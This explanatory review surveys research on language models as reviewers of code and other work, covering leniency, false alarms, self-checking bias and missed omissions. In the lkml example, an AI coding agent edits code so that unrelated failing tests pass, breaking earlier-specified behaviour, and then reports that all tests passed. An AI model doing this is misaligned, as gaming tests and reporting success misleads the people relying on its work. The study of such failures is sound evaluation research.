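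The pairing also limits the experiment to requests that the same model got wrong once and right once, so requests that a model always gets right are missing. The strict reviewers might give fewer false alarms on routine work.

The experiment therefore measures whether a review helps after a capable agent has finished and tested its work. Automated coding pipelines run their review step at this same point, so the selection makes the test more realistic for that use. The experiment doesn't measure how well the same models would review a beginner's code.

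### Unclear requests or poor reading?

Reviewers may also have accepted "wrong" code because nothing in the request ruled it out. A model wrote each BOBA-Bench request from the tests that the project's developers had added. Three models from different companies then compared the wording with those tests until all three accepted it. Because these models could see the tests, they could easily have missed a requirement that the request left out. No human has yet reviewed the requests.

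Cuadron and Gupta had a model classify all 4,787 failures from the agents' first attempts by cause. It classified 1,733 as possible benchmark faults or as having no clear cause. A second model re-ran those and attributed 795, about a sixth of all failures, to a hidden test that was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. The labels are rough, since two judge models chose the same one only 55% of the time in an earlier comparison. Still, some of the code that counts as wrong in the review experiment was probably acceptable.

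Other failures are real but hard to recognise from the request alone. In 24% of all failures, the new code passes every test for its own request and fails only because it breaks something that used to work. Among the first failures in a series, the share is 39%. Most of the reviewed code came from projects without an earlier failure, so the share in the review sample is probably between 24% and 39%.

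One such failure happened in lkml, a library for a data-modelling language. Two earlier requests had specified that a named entry starts with its name and an opening brace, with no colon between them. The project still contained two old tests that required a colon, because the updated versions were among the hidden tests. The next request asked Claude Fable 5 only to add a method for lists. Fable recognised that the two failing tests were unrelated to its task, but added the colon anyway to make them pass. This broke the behaviour specified in the two earlier requests, but Fable reported that all 87 tests passed.

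A reviewer who ran the visible tests on that code would see the wrong version pass and the correct version fail twice. Cuadron and Gupta chose this example for its clarity, so cases like it may be rare. In such cases, running the tests makes a reviewer's verdict worse.

Even together, these two explanations can't fully explain the leniency. Suppose 17% of the wrong implementations were actually acceptable, another 39% broke something no reviewer could have known about, and the reviewers accepted all of these. Opus 5.5 would then have caught about half of the remaining 44%, and the other six lenient models about a quarter at most. Many of these remaining errors would be ordinary ones, such as an omitted requirement or an incorrect calculation.

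The false alarms need a different explanation, because the correct implementations pass every hidden test. A possible explanation comes from a separate trial, in which four models wrote test suites from the request alone and Cuadron and Gupta ran those suites on the developers' own correct code. The code passed GPT-5.6's suites in 30% of cases and Fable 5's in 56%, the highest rate of the four. When a suite fails correct code, either the model misread the request and tested for something it doesn't require, or the request was ambiguous and the model interpreted it differently from the developers. The pass rates alone don't show which of these happened.

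Such tests also explain why being able to run code helped so little, since a test is useful only if the reviewer knows what the result should be. Reviewers wrote tests that ran and exercised the code in 94–98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changes none of the rates by more than two points. The wrong version failed the tests and the correct one passed in 13% of pairs for Opus 5.5, and in fewer for every other model.

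### Choosing between two programs

Models do much better when they see a right and a wrong program side by side and have to pick one. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 5,352 such pairs, built from programming-contest problems. The candidates are complete programs in some pairs, repairs to a faulty program in others, and test cases in 840. The models couldn't run any code, and they judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

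Across the three tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 82% of the time on average and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 80% of the time. Models that don't reason at length before answering scored below 60%.

The same study shows how much it helps to see both programs side by side. Jiang and colleagues also had ten of the models score each program separately from 1 to 5, then compared the two scores. The right and wrong programs tied in 37–60% of pairs, depending on the model. QwQ-32B, for instance, scored the right program higher in 46% of pairs, lower in 7%, and the same in 47%. If a coin flip settles the ties, it is right 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together. With ties settled this way, all ten models did better when they saw both programs together, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

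These ties resemble the result in BOBA-Bench, where reviewers mostly gave both versions the same verdict. Comparing two versions gives the judge their differences as clues. It also means the judge doesn't have to decide how good code must be to pass, because one of the two is known to be right.

The format can't explain all of the gap between the two studies, though. QwQ-32B reached 69% with separate scores, while Opus 5.5 had a balanced accuracy of about 58% in BOBA-Bench, even though Opus is a far stronger model and could run the code. The kind of code being reviewed must matter too. A contest problem is self-contained, but a change to an existing project also has to preserve behaviour that the request may not mention. The errors in BOBA-Bench also come from stronger generators, which probably makes them harder to find, as it does in mathematics.

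CodeJudgeBench may show the same effect. Averaged over 12 judges, accuracy was 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this gap may come from differences in the problems, because the benchmark includes a problem for a given generator only if that generator produced both right and wrong answers to it.

The benchmark's scores for easy, medium and hard pairs are less informative. Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many of the best judges got them right, so judges are bound to score badly on the hard ones.

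In side-by-side judging, swapping the order of the two programs changed some models' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet consistently favoured the second program, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by order. Accuracy also drops when a correct program has to win several comparisons. Jiang and colleagues drew five candidates per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every wrong one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the candidates, no judge succeeded more than 44% of the time.

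A developer with a single finished program can't use this advantage directly. The generator could write a second version for comparison, but both might be wrong, in which case a judge that has to choose between them will pick a wrong program.

### Edits that leave the behaviour unchanged

Changing the names and comments in a program doesn't affect what it does, so a reviewer that follows the logic should reach the same conclusion after the change. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, tested this on 1,307 Python and Java programs. They planted a simple one-line fault in each, such as a loop that stops one step early, then gave ten models the program and a description of what it should do, and asked them to name the faulty line. To exclude cases where the description was too vague, the team kept only faults that at least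 one model could find.

Whenever a model found a fault, the researchers edited the program without changing its behaviour and asked the model to check it again. They renamed variables, replaced comments with misleading ones, shuffled the order of functions or inserted dead code, meaning lines that never run or have no effect. In 78% of cases, the model no longer found the fault. Dead code had the largest effect, and the models found only about 20% of the faults again after it was inserted.

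In one example, a program places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, but a loop that checks one of the diagonals stops a row too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the faulty line. Haroon and colleagues then renamed the main function `howManyQueens` and the board `final_result`, and added a comment that described the code as counting the queens on the board. The bug was unchanged, but Sonnet now identified a harmless line elsewhere in the program as the faulty one.

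The 78% probably overstates the effect of the edits. The study follows up only on successes, some of which will have been lucky, and a model might fail those on a second try even without any edits. The models are also older than those in BOBA-Bench, although newer versions of Claude and Gemini improved on their predecessors by only 1–2%. Every program contained a fault, so the study doesn't measure false alarms.

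Models were also better at locating faults near the start of a program. Of the faults they located, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last, although the researchers had spread the faults over all four quarters.

Comments are the most worrying influence on code review. A model that misinterprets a request is likely to choose names and write comments that fit its misinterpretation, and these may mislead the reviewer. Removing all comments doesn't solve the problem, because accurate ones are useful. In CodeJudgeBench, removing comments lowered average accuracy by about one point.

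### Catches without false alarms

Few evaluations of code review report both how many errors a model catches and how often it rejects correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports both for five models on three sets of short programming exercises. The models often rejected correct programs more frequently than they accepted buggy ones, and asking them for explanations and fixes made the false alarms worse. On these exercises, Claude 4.5 often accepted no more than 6–7% of the buggy programs, but in BOBA-Bench the four Claude models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. Leniency can thus vary within a model family, and a reviewer that seems too strict on small exercises may approve most wrong code in a real project.

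Evaluations on pull requests (code changes that a developer submits for review) usually report precision and recall instead of a false-alarm rate. Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that point to a real defect, and recall is the catch rate. A reviewer can comment on any line, so there is no obvious number of correct items from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports precision and recall for reviews that run over several rounds of discussion and revision. Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 made cautious predictions and so had consistently low recall. Existing review tools also struggled with defects that become apparent only as the discussion and the code develop.

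Precision, the share of a tool's objections that are justified, depends on how many of the changes contain a defect. If a tool catches 60% of faulty pull requests and objects to 3% of sound ones, about 69% of its objections would be justified when one pull request in ten is faulty, but only about 17% when one in a hundred is. A benchmark full of known bugs will therefore overstate the tool's precision on a project where most changes are fine.

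The number of bugs a review tool has found, which companies like to advertise, is a poor measure of the tool on its own, because a tool can find more bugs by objecting more often. GPT-6 Astra had the highest catch rate of the ten reviewers in BOBA-Bench. It caught nearly 60% of the faulty changes that leading coding agents submitted as finished, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones, so rejecting changes at random at a similar rate would work almost as well.

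A raw count of bugs is weaker still, since it also grows with the amount of code reviewed and leaves out the bugs that the tool missed. Suppose two tools review the same 1,000 pull requests, of which 100 are faulty:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes caught | 60 | 80 |
| Sound changes rejected | 27 | 450 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 69% | 15% |
| Youden's J | 0.57 | 0.30 |

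Tool B has the better headline result, but its users have to investigate more than six rejections for each faulty change they find. Most teams would be better off with Tool A, unless a missed bug is extremely expensive.

High accuracy figures can also come from a narrower task. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) studied how well models filter warnings from static analysers, which are conventional programs that search code for known bug patterns without running it. The best method separated real warnings from false ones with 93–94% accuracy on industry data. The model only has to confirm or dismiss suspected problems that the analyser has already located and named, so it is never given the bugs that the analyser missed.

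Measuring false alarms requires code changes that are known to be correct, and these are harder to obtain than bugs. Merged pull requests are one source, but some contain defects that nobody has noticed, and a reviewer that reports one would be wrongly counted as raising a false alarm. The correct implementations in BOBA-Bench are more reliable because they have passed hidden tests, although those tests can also miss errors.

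## Is a model worse at checking its own work than another model's?

A model is usually worse at checking its own work than another model's, especially when it checks the work in the same conversation that produced it. Starting a new conversation helps, but the model may still approve its own errors more readily than another model's. The size of this difference is hard to measure because some models' errors are harder for every checker to find. Self-checking is common in software development. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote, though the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review.

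### Four reasons a self-check might fail

Suppose a model writes the interval function with `<` where the request needs `<=`, then reviews the function and approves it. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The model can't work out what the function does when two intervals touch. It would miss the same error in anyone's code.
- It misreads the request in the same way both times, so the wrong behaviour looks right to it. A model that read the request correctly would object.
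- It favours code that resembles what it would write itself.
- It has just presented the function as finished, and the conversation anchors it to that position.

The remedies differ. A new conversation deals with anchoring, but it won't help if the model misreads the request every time.

One experiment could separate all four. Researchers would collect wrong programs from several models and have every model review every program in a new conversation, without saying which model wrote it. They would then have each model review its own programs in the conversations where it wrote them. Finally, they would repeat the first set of reviews with the variable names and layout changed but the errors kept.

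If a model misses an error in the original conversation but catches it in a new one, the cause is anchoring. If it catches the error only after the code is rewritten to look different, the cause is a preference for familiar text. An error that it misses in every version, whoever wrote it, is probably beyond its ability. With a shared misreading, the model would miss its own errors even in a new conversation and after the rewrite, but would catch equally hard errors by other models.

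A model may accept more of its own wrong programs than another model's because its errors are harder to detect, not because it favours its own work. Suppose model A accepts 60% of its own wrong programs and 40% of model B's, while B accepts 50% of A's and 30% of its own. Both models' acceptance rates are 20 percentage points higher for A's wrong programs than for B's, so A's errors are harder to detect and neither model favours itself. A fair test therefore needs at least two models that check each other's work as well as their own.

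### Checking in the same conversation

Early studies reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced some of those gains to systems that used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. Under that setup, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Accuracy could hardly have fallen, because the model only revised wrong answers. When GPT-4 had to decide whether to change an answer without knowing the correct one, its accuracy fell to 91.5%, and to 89.0% after a second round.

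Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. But they didn't have the models review answers from other sources in the same way, so their results can't show whether models are worse at checking their own answers.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made that comparison by showing models the same error in two places. In one version, the wrong answer was in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model could carry on writing. In the other, it was in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. Tsui then counted how often the model reached the right answer. If $a_{\text{own}}$ is that share when the error is in the model's own text and $a_{\text{user}}$ is the share when it is in the user's message, then

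$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}.$$

A blind spot of 0% means the position of the error makes no difference, and 100% means the model never recovers from an error in its own text. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The table shows how often these models reached the right answer on each of the three sets of questions.

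| Error | In the model's own text | In the user's message | In its own text, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivial question, such as 1 + 1 = 3 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| Error planted in a solution to a word problem | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Genuine model error in harder mathematics | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41%. On the trivial questions, it corrected almost every error in the user's message but only 43% of those in its own text.

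The last column of the table shows the effect of adding the word "Wait" after the error, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. The word gives no information about the problem, so lack of knowledge can't explain the failure on these errors. The models must already have been able to find the right answer but didn't use that ability until something prompted them to.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Examples that teach models to follow instructions usually contain polished answers, and in the five such datasets Tsui examined, the median example had no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In one dataset written by a reasoning model, the median example had 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on just 5,306 reasoning examples, nearly all non-mathematical, raised its recovery rate on word problems with planted errors from 2% to 36%. Models already trained to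 reason at length had little or no blind spot.

However, the experiment differs from an actual review because nobody asks the model to check anything. When the error is in its own text, the model can end its reply, but when the error is in the user's message, it has to write something and may just answer the question from scratch. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose text it is from the effect of starting a new turn. The test also contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one, which Huang and colleagues' results suggest could be a real problem.

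The results were also much less encouraging for natural errors. Tsui took wrong answers that three small models had produced on their own and showed each model its own errors in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4–11% of cases. These are errors that the models could have corrected but hadn't. In the other 89–96%, the models may have been unable to solve the problem or may have repeated the mistake. Planted errors are often in problems that a model can solve, whereas its natural errors are concentrated in problems that are hard for it. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use.

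*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested a task closer to ordinary code review. Models wrote patches for bug reports from SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from open-source projects, and rated each patch for correctness from 0 to 10. They rated it either in the conversation where they had written it or in a new one where the user supplied it.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. It was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the patch in its next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. AUROC fell because the ratings rose more for wrong patches than for correct ones.

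An AUROC of 0.99 is far better than any reviewer in BOBA-Bench achieved. Khullar and colleagues' models wrote each patch in a single step, so their failures were probably more obvious than those of agents that test their work before submitting it. The drop from 0.99 is therefore more informative than the 0.99 itself.

Telling a model explicitly that it had written the patch made little difference, so disguising the author in the prompt is unlikely to help much. Allowing more reasoning before the rating didn't reliably reduce the bias either. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when the researchers inserted another model's work into the conversation as though the rater had written it. So the layout of the conversation can't be the whole cause, and it seems to matter that the model actually produced the text. Tsui found a large effect with errors the models hadn't made themselves, but those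 models were continuing a reply rather than rating it.

The 10 models in Khullar and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the precaution is easy, since a developer only has to paste the finished work into a new conversation.

### Checking in a new conversation

A new conversation removes the anchoring, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training or how it writes. Lu and colleagues tested for remaining bias in 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks including Sudoku, word problems and science questions. Each checker received a problem and a proposed answer, then reasoned about them before giving a verdict.

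Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when it checked another model from its own family (such as two sizes of Llama 3), and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from models in other families.

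Some of this pattern would appear even without bias. A strong model makes few errors, so even a perfect self-check can't improve its results much. The models it checks in other families are weaker on average, so they have more errors to fix, and those errors are easier to catch. Measuring how often a model accepts wrong answers corrects for the number of errors but not for their difficulty, since the few errors a strong model makes tend to be hard to catch.

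Lu and colleagues also compared the models' solutions by converting each one into a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists were. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers, both within and across model families. This result is equally consistent with models sharing mistaken beliefs and with models preferring familiar text, because the measure reflects both a solution's content and its wording.

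Gains were also larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions that test knowledge. A model that doesn't know a fact is poor at checking answers that depend on it, whichever model wrote them.

#### Do reasoning models check themselves already?

The newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, while older models gained a little. Lu and colleagues propose that reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem, so a second check would find little more. To test this, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

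The proposal is plausible and agrees with Tsui's finding that reasoning models readily correct errors in their own text. If a model has already looked for mistakes and fixed the ones it recognised, the remaining mistakes are ones it tends to miss. But the evidence is weak, because a model can write "let me check" without checking anything useful, and with only four model families, any other difference between the old and new models could explain the result.

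Comparing models before and after this kind of training gives some further support. In both Qwen families, training made the models better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

#### Allowing for harder errors

*Verification Mirage* (2026) deals better with the problem that some errors are harder to spot than others. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. The analysis allowed for how lenient each checker was, how convincing each generator's errors were and which dataset a question came from. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models'. They weren't told which model had written each answer, so they can't have been reacting to a label, but they may have made the same mistake again when checking or favoured an answer in their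 own style.

Shared mistakes would also explain why, in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two sessions of the same model agreed more on which errors they reported than sessions of two different models did.

In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and each other's proofs for mathematical olympiad problems. The results varied by model. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs. GPT-5 also had its lowest catch rate on Gemini's proofs, so the cause was probably that Gemini's errors were harder to find, rather than a bias in how Gemini checks its own work. All three models, including Claude, caught the largest share of errors in Claude's proofs.

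Only one of the three models did worst on its own errors, and that result has a good alternative explanation. Pandit and colleagues still conclude that GPT-5 is the more reliable self-critic of the top two. To separate bias from difficulty, we would need to check whether Gemini's catch rate drops more on its own solutions than GPT-5's does on those same solutions.

The evidence of self-favouring is clearer for correct steps. Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was also more likely to accept its own correct steps, although its rates varied less. A self-check may therefore raise fewer false alarms than a check by another model, perhaps because a model follows its own reasoning more easily. The OpenAI reviewers in BOBA-Bench were similarly lenient with their own code, but they were lenient with wrong code as well as correct code.

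### Can a model find flaws it has just written?

Some results make self-checking look much better. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, had five models write short programs for tasks where security matters, such as allocating memory or storing passwords. An automated solver then proved some of the programs vulnerable by finding inputs that trigger their flaws. In a typical case, a C program multiplies the number of items by their size to decide how much memory to reserve. If there are enough items, the multiplication overflows and the program reserves too little.

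Each model then reviewed its own vulnerable programs for security problems, and together they flagged 70 of 89, or 79%. Results ranged from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to all 17 for Mistral Large. The other three were Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five are well behind current models.

This is good evidence that a model can recognise flaws of a kind it has just produced, at least when it is told what kind to look for. Asking for secure code in the first place helped far less. In a separate trial on the same 50 tasks, explicit security instructions lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

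But Blain and Noiseux report no control set of safe programs, so Mistral's perfect score could mean that it read the code carefully or that it would flag any program. A reviewer asked for vulnerabilities can probably find something to criticise in most short C programs. Without a false-alarm rate, the 79% can't be compared with the catch rates of reviewers that also had to recognise correct code.

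The models also reviewed only their own programs, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better or worse on programs they hadn't written. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool labelled the code, so they have a commercial interest.

Self-favouring may also depend on how subjective the task is. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models would resist a correction to their own draft when a program had verified that the correction was right. The models showed little or no extra resistance when the draft was their own. According to the paper, self-preference is clearest when models score or compare the quality of free-form text. However, the models in this test only had to accept a correction, which is easier than finding the error themselves.

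### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can't easily tell from a model's answers alone whether it lacks some knowledge or fails to use it. They can sometimes find out by examining the model's internal activity.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, on very simple sums. Every model could complete the sums perfectly, producing 13 when given 5 + 8, for example. But when judging a finished solution, they mostly just checked whether its numbers agreed with each other.

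The models often detected the conflict when a solution stated that 5 + 8 = 16 and then concluded that Jane has 13 apples, but all four had serious trouble when it gave 16 in both places. On pairs of one flawed and one sound solution, the weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, judged about 60% correctly when the wrong number appeared once and 12% when it appeared twice.

The order of processing explains the gap. A language model processes text through a series of layers. These models compared the numbers in the middle layers, but the correct sum only became available in later ones, so the check couldn't use it. When the researchers copied activity from a late layer back into an early one, they largely closed the gap.

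This limit applies to checking in general, because the solutions came from templates, not from the models themselves. It may apply mainly to quick verdicts, since the models answered immediately with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". A model that first writes out the sum can compare its result with the given solution. The finding still shows how a checker can have the necessary knowledge and approve an error anyway. It may also help explain why checkers miss strong generators' errors, which tend to be consistent.

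Tsui compared two models' internal activity when an error was in their own text with their activity when it was in the user's message. The difference was similar across sets of questions. Subtracting it from Llama-3.1-8B's activity made the model treat its own text more like the user's, and its recovery from planted errors in word problems rose from 2% to as much as 31%, compared with 65% when the error was in the user's message. Adding "Wait" hardly changed this part of the activity, so there seem to be at least two separate ways to make a model reconsider.

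Reasoning models sometimes correct an error without showing that they noticed it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning. In one case, the model carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, then gave the correct final answer, $18. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 series did this in 55–78% of the GSM8K problems and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. The effect persisted when the researchers hid the original question, so the models weren't just solving the problem again.

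Natural errors rarely triggered this silent correction. On GSM8K, when the same three models' own reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, they still gave the right final answer only 7–11% of the time, close to the 4–11% that Tsui found by a different method. Planted errors may be easier to detect because they conflict with what the model would otherwise have written, a conflict that may be absent when the error is the model's own.

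Phan and colleagues then isolated the internal signal that accompanied the silent corrections and strengthened it while models looked for the faulty step in other solutions. On ProcessBench, the models found about 5% more of the errors, though some also rejected slightly more correct solutions. Weakening the signal made them worse at finding errors. The small gain from strengthening it suggests that these models have not silently noticed most of the errors they miss.

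## Which kinds of error do checkers miss most?

Checkers are worst at noticing omissions, such as a skipped step in an argument or an allergy left out of a medical note. Several studies found this in quite different kinds of material. There is less evidence about other kinds of error, and only one small experiment supports the claim that stronger models make "deeper" errors.

It helps to sort errors by what a checker has to do to see them. Suppose a model writes the note for a doctor's appointment about a child's earache, and a checker has the transcript. The note could contain four quite different errors:

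| What the checker must do | Error in the note |
|---|---|
| Recompute something | The dose is 15 mg per kg and the child weighs 20 kg, but the note gives 400 mg instead of 300 mg |
| Compare two passages | The parent said the left ear hurt, but the note records the right ear |
| Notice that something is absent | The parent mentioned a penicillin allergy, but the note leaves it out |
| Know a fact or intention outside the text | The note recommends aspirin for the fever, which doctors generally avoid giving to children |

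An error can move to another row if the checker has more information. For example, a checker that has a prescribing guide only needs to compare two passages to find the aspirin error.

### Omissions

*Critical or Compliant?* compares omissions directly with other errors. It uses 400 moral scenarios, each an image with a short description, and step-by-step explanations of whether the behaviour is acceptable. The researchers left some explanations unchanged and planted one error in each of the others. For an omission, they removed a sentence that the conclusion depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they reversed the claim in such a sentence, and for a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

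Each of 800 people then read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the same explanations for errors.

| Planted error | Caught by people | Caught by models (worst to best) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Hallucination | 66% | 50–88% |

The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap. A missing step isn't obviously a "factual or logical error", so a checker could notice one and still answer no. Listing the types of error in the prompt closed much of the gap, but only 79% of omissions were caught, compared with 98% of contradictions and 99% of hallucinations, so the wording doesn't explain all of it. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which prompt produced the six models' results, which makes their exact figures hard to interpret.

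Clinical notes are a better test, because the transcript shows what the patient and doctor said. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used 495 pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. A GPT-family model judged the notes against the transcript in eight set-ups, which varied the question, the form of the answer and the number of repetitions. When the error was an added or altered statement, the model scored the note with the error below the other note in 79–94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was 50–63%, and chance would give 50%.

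A checker in real use sees only one note, which makes the task harder. When Fox and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness as well as accuracy, the model flagged 40–42% of notes with an omission but also 32% of clean ones. A Gemini-family model showed a similar gap between omissions and other errors. Fox works at Composo, whose production judge was among those tested and had the same weakness.

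#### Why an absence is hard to see

An omission leaves no text for the checker to examine. In the earache note, a checker can look for support in the transcript for each sentence. This exposes the wrong ear, because the note has "right" where the parent said "left". But no sentence in the note concerns the allergy, so a checker could verify every sentence perfectly and still miss the omission.

To find the missing allergy, the checker has to list what the parent said and search the note for each item. It must also decide which items matter, since a good note leaves out much of the conversation. Fox and colleagues tried a crude version of this with about 62 facts per consultation, and it flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

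A more selective list worked better. A model extracted the medically important facts from the transcript, then marked each as present in or absent from the note. This method ranked the two notes correctly in about 79% of omission pairs, compared with about 60% for the best ordinary judge on the same pairs. The improvement supports the explanation, because the list gives the checker specific facts to look for.

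Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) propose in *AbsenceBench* that models miss omissions because attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, has no word to attend to in a gap. The team removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked for the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%. Marking each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average.

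That result fits the attention explanation but doesn't establish it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help any reader. The models in this study were also much better at finding inserted lines, but those lines came from *Harry Potter* and would have stood out in a poem or a code change.

#### How general is the problem?

Checkers also tend to overlook missing entries in answer keys. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models caught planted wrong entries 6–7 times as often as entries that had been deliberately removed. Some of this difference arose because the models tended to call entries wrong even when they were correct. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, the catch rates were 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones. Checkers also often accept unsupported steps in mathematical proofs.

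People may have this weakness to a lesser degree. They were worse at finding omissions in the moral explanations, but Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, about a quarter to a third of each.

Omissions are also common. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54–86% of all errors. A checker tested mainly on contradictions and invented facts could therefore catch a much smaller share of errors in real notes than its test score suggests.

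### Errors in what the text does contain

Checkers usually do better when the error is on the page, but the results vary too much to rank the other three kinds.

Contradictions were easy to catch in the short moral explanations, but models can miss them completely in scientific papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests two open models on 145 known errors in manuscripts. Pixtral-Large caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims and wrong p-values, while Qwen2.5-VL caught 17–28%. Neither caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that a quantity rose when it fell, even with the figures available. This may be partly because the relevant passages in a paper can be pages apart. The models were also weak reviewers in general, catching 12% of all errors with an ordinary prompt and 22% when told to verify the manuscript.

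Checkers can miss errors that leave the structure of the work looking right. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) checks mathematical models that a language model has written from descriptions of planning problems. Its check of the solution caught 95% of errors in the choice of variables and 94% of errors in the objective, but only 79% of errors in the constraints and 72% of wrong parameter values. A wrong parameter is easy to miss if the equation still makes sense, because the checker has to go back to the description to find the right number.

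A checker may miss errors that depend on outside knowledge because it lacks the relevant fact. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checking, GPT-5.1 caught 85% of references with the wrong journal or conference, 58% of those with a slightly altered title and 45% of those with swapped authors. Each type had only 26–76 examples, so the ranking is uncertain.

#### Expert subjects

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find errors that experts had identified in medicine, science, law and several other subjects. In the results below, a checker got credit only if its explanation matched the expert's, according to a judge model. The best model varied by subject, but all were from 2025 or earlier, with o3 and Claude Opus 4 among the strongest.

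| Material | Flaws identified by the best model | By human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Solutions to graduate-level science questions | 69% | not measured |
| Solutions in mathematics and related subjects | 87% | not measured |
| Sentences about US law | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban, an invented language | 87% | 87% |
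| Arguments about code with a wrong conclusion | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about code with a right conclusion | 40% | 26% |

The science questions were difficult partly because experts had revised most of the flawed solutions to make them more convincing to non-experts, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier, longer version of the paper. When o3 could also see the correct solution, it identified 79% of the first errors, so it probably missed some errors without that solution because it lacked knowledge. The other missed errors may include cases where o3 and the expert disagreed about which step went wrong first.

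The lowest score, 40%, is for arguments in which a model correctly states whether a program works but gives flawed reasons. A checker that works out the answer itself and compares conclusions will find no conflict, so it has to examine the reasoning to catch the flaw. Human experts also did badly, which suggests that some of these flaws are debatable. The score comes from one study of one kind of argument, but it fits the finding in mathematics that checkers tend to re-solve a problem and compare answers.

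A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but worse at explaining the flaw. This difference matters a lot if someone uses the explanation to fix the solution.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

A checker can detect that a solution is wrong but pick out the wrong step as the error. Suppose a train with a top speed of 50 km/h covers 60 km in 90 minutes, and a solution calculates its average speed. The solution converts 90 minutes to 0.9 hours, then divides 60 by 0.9 and gets about 67 km/h. A checker may reject the second step because the impossible speed appears there. But the division is correct, and redoing it won't fix the error in the conversion.

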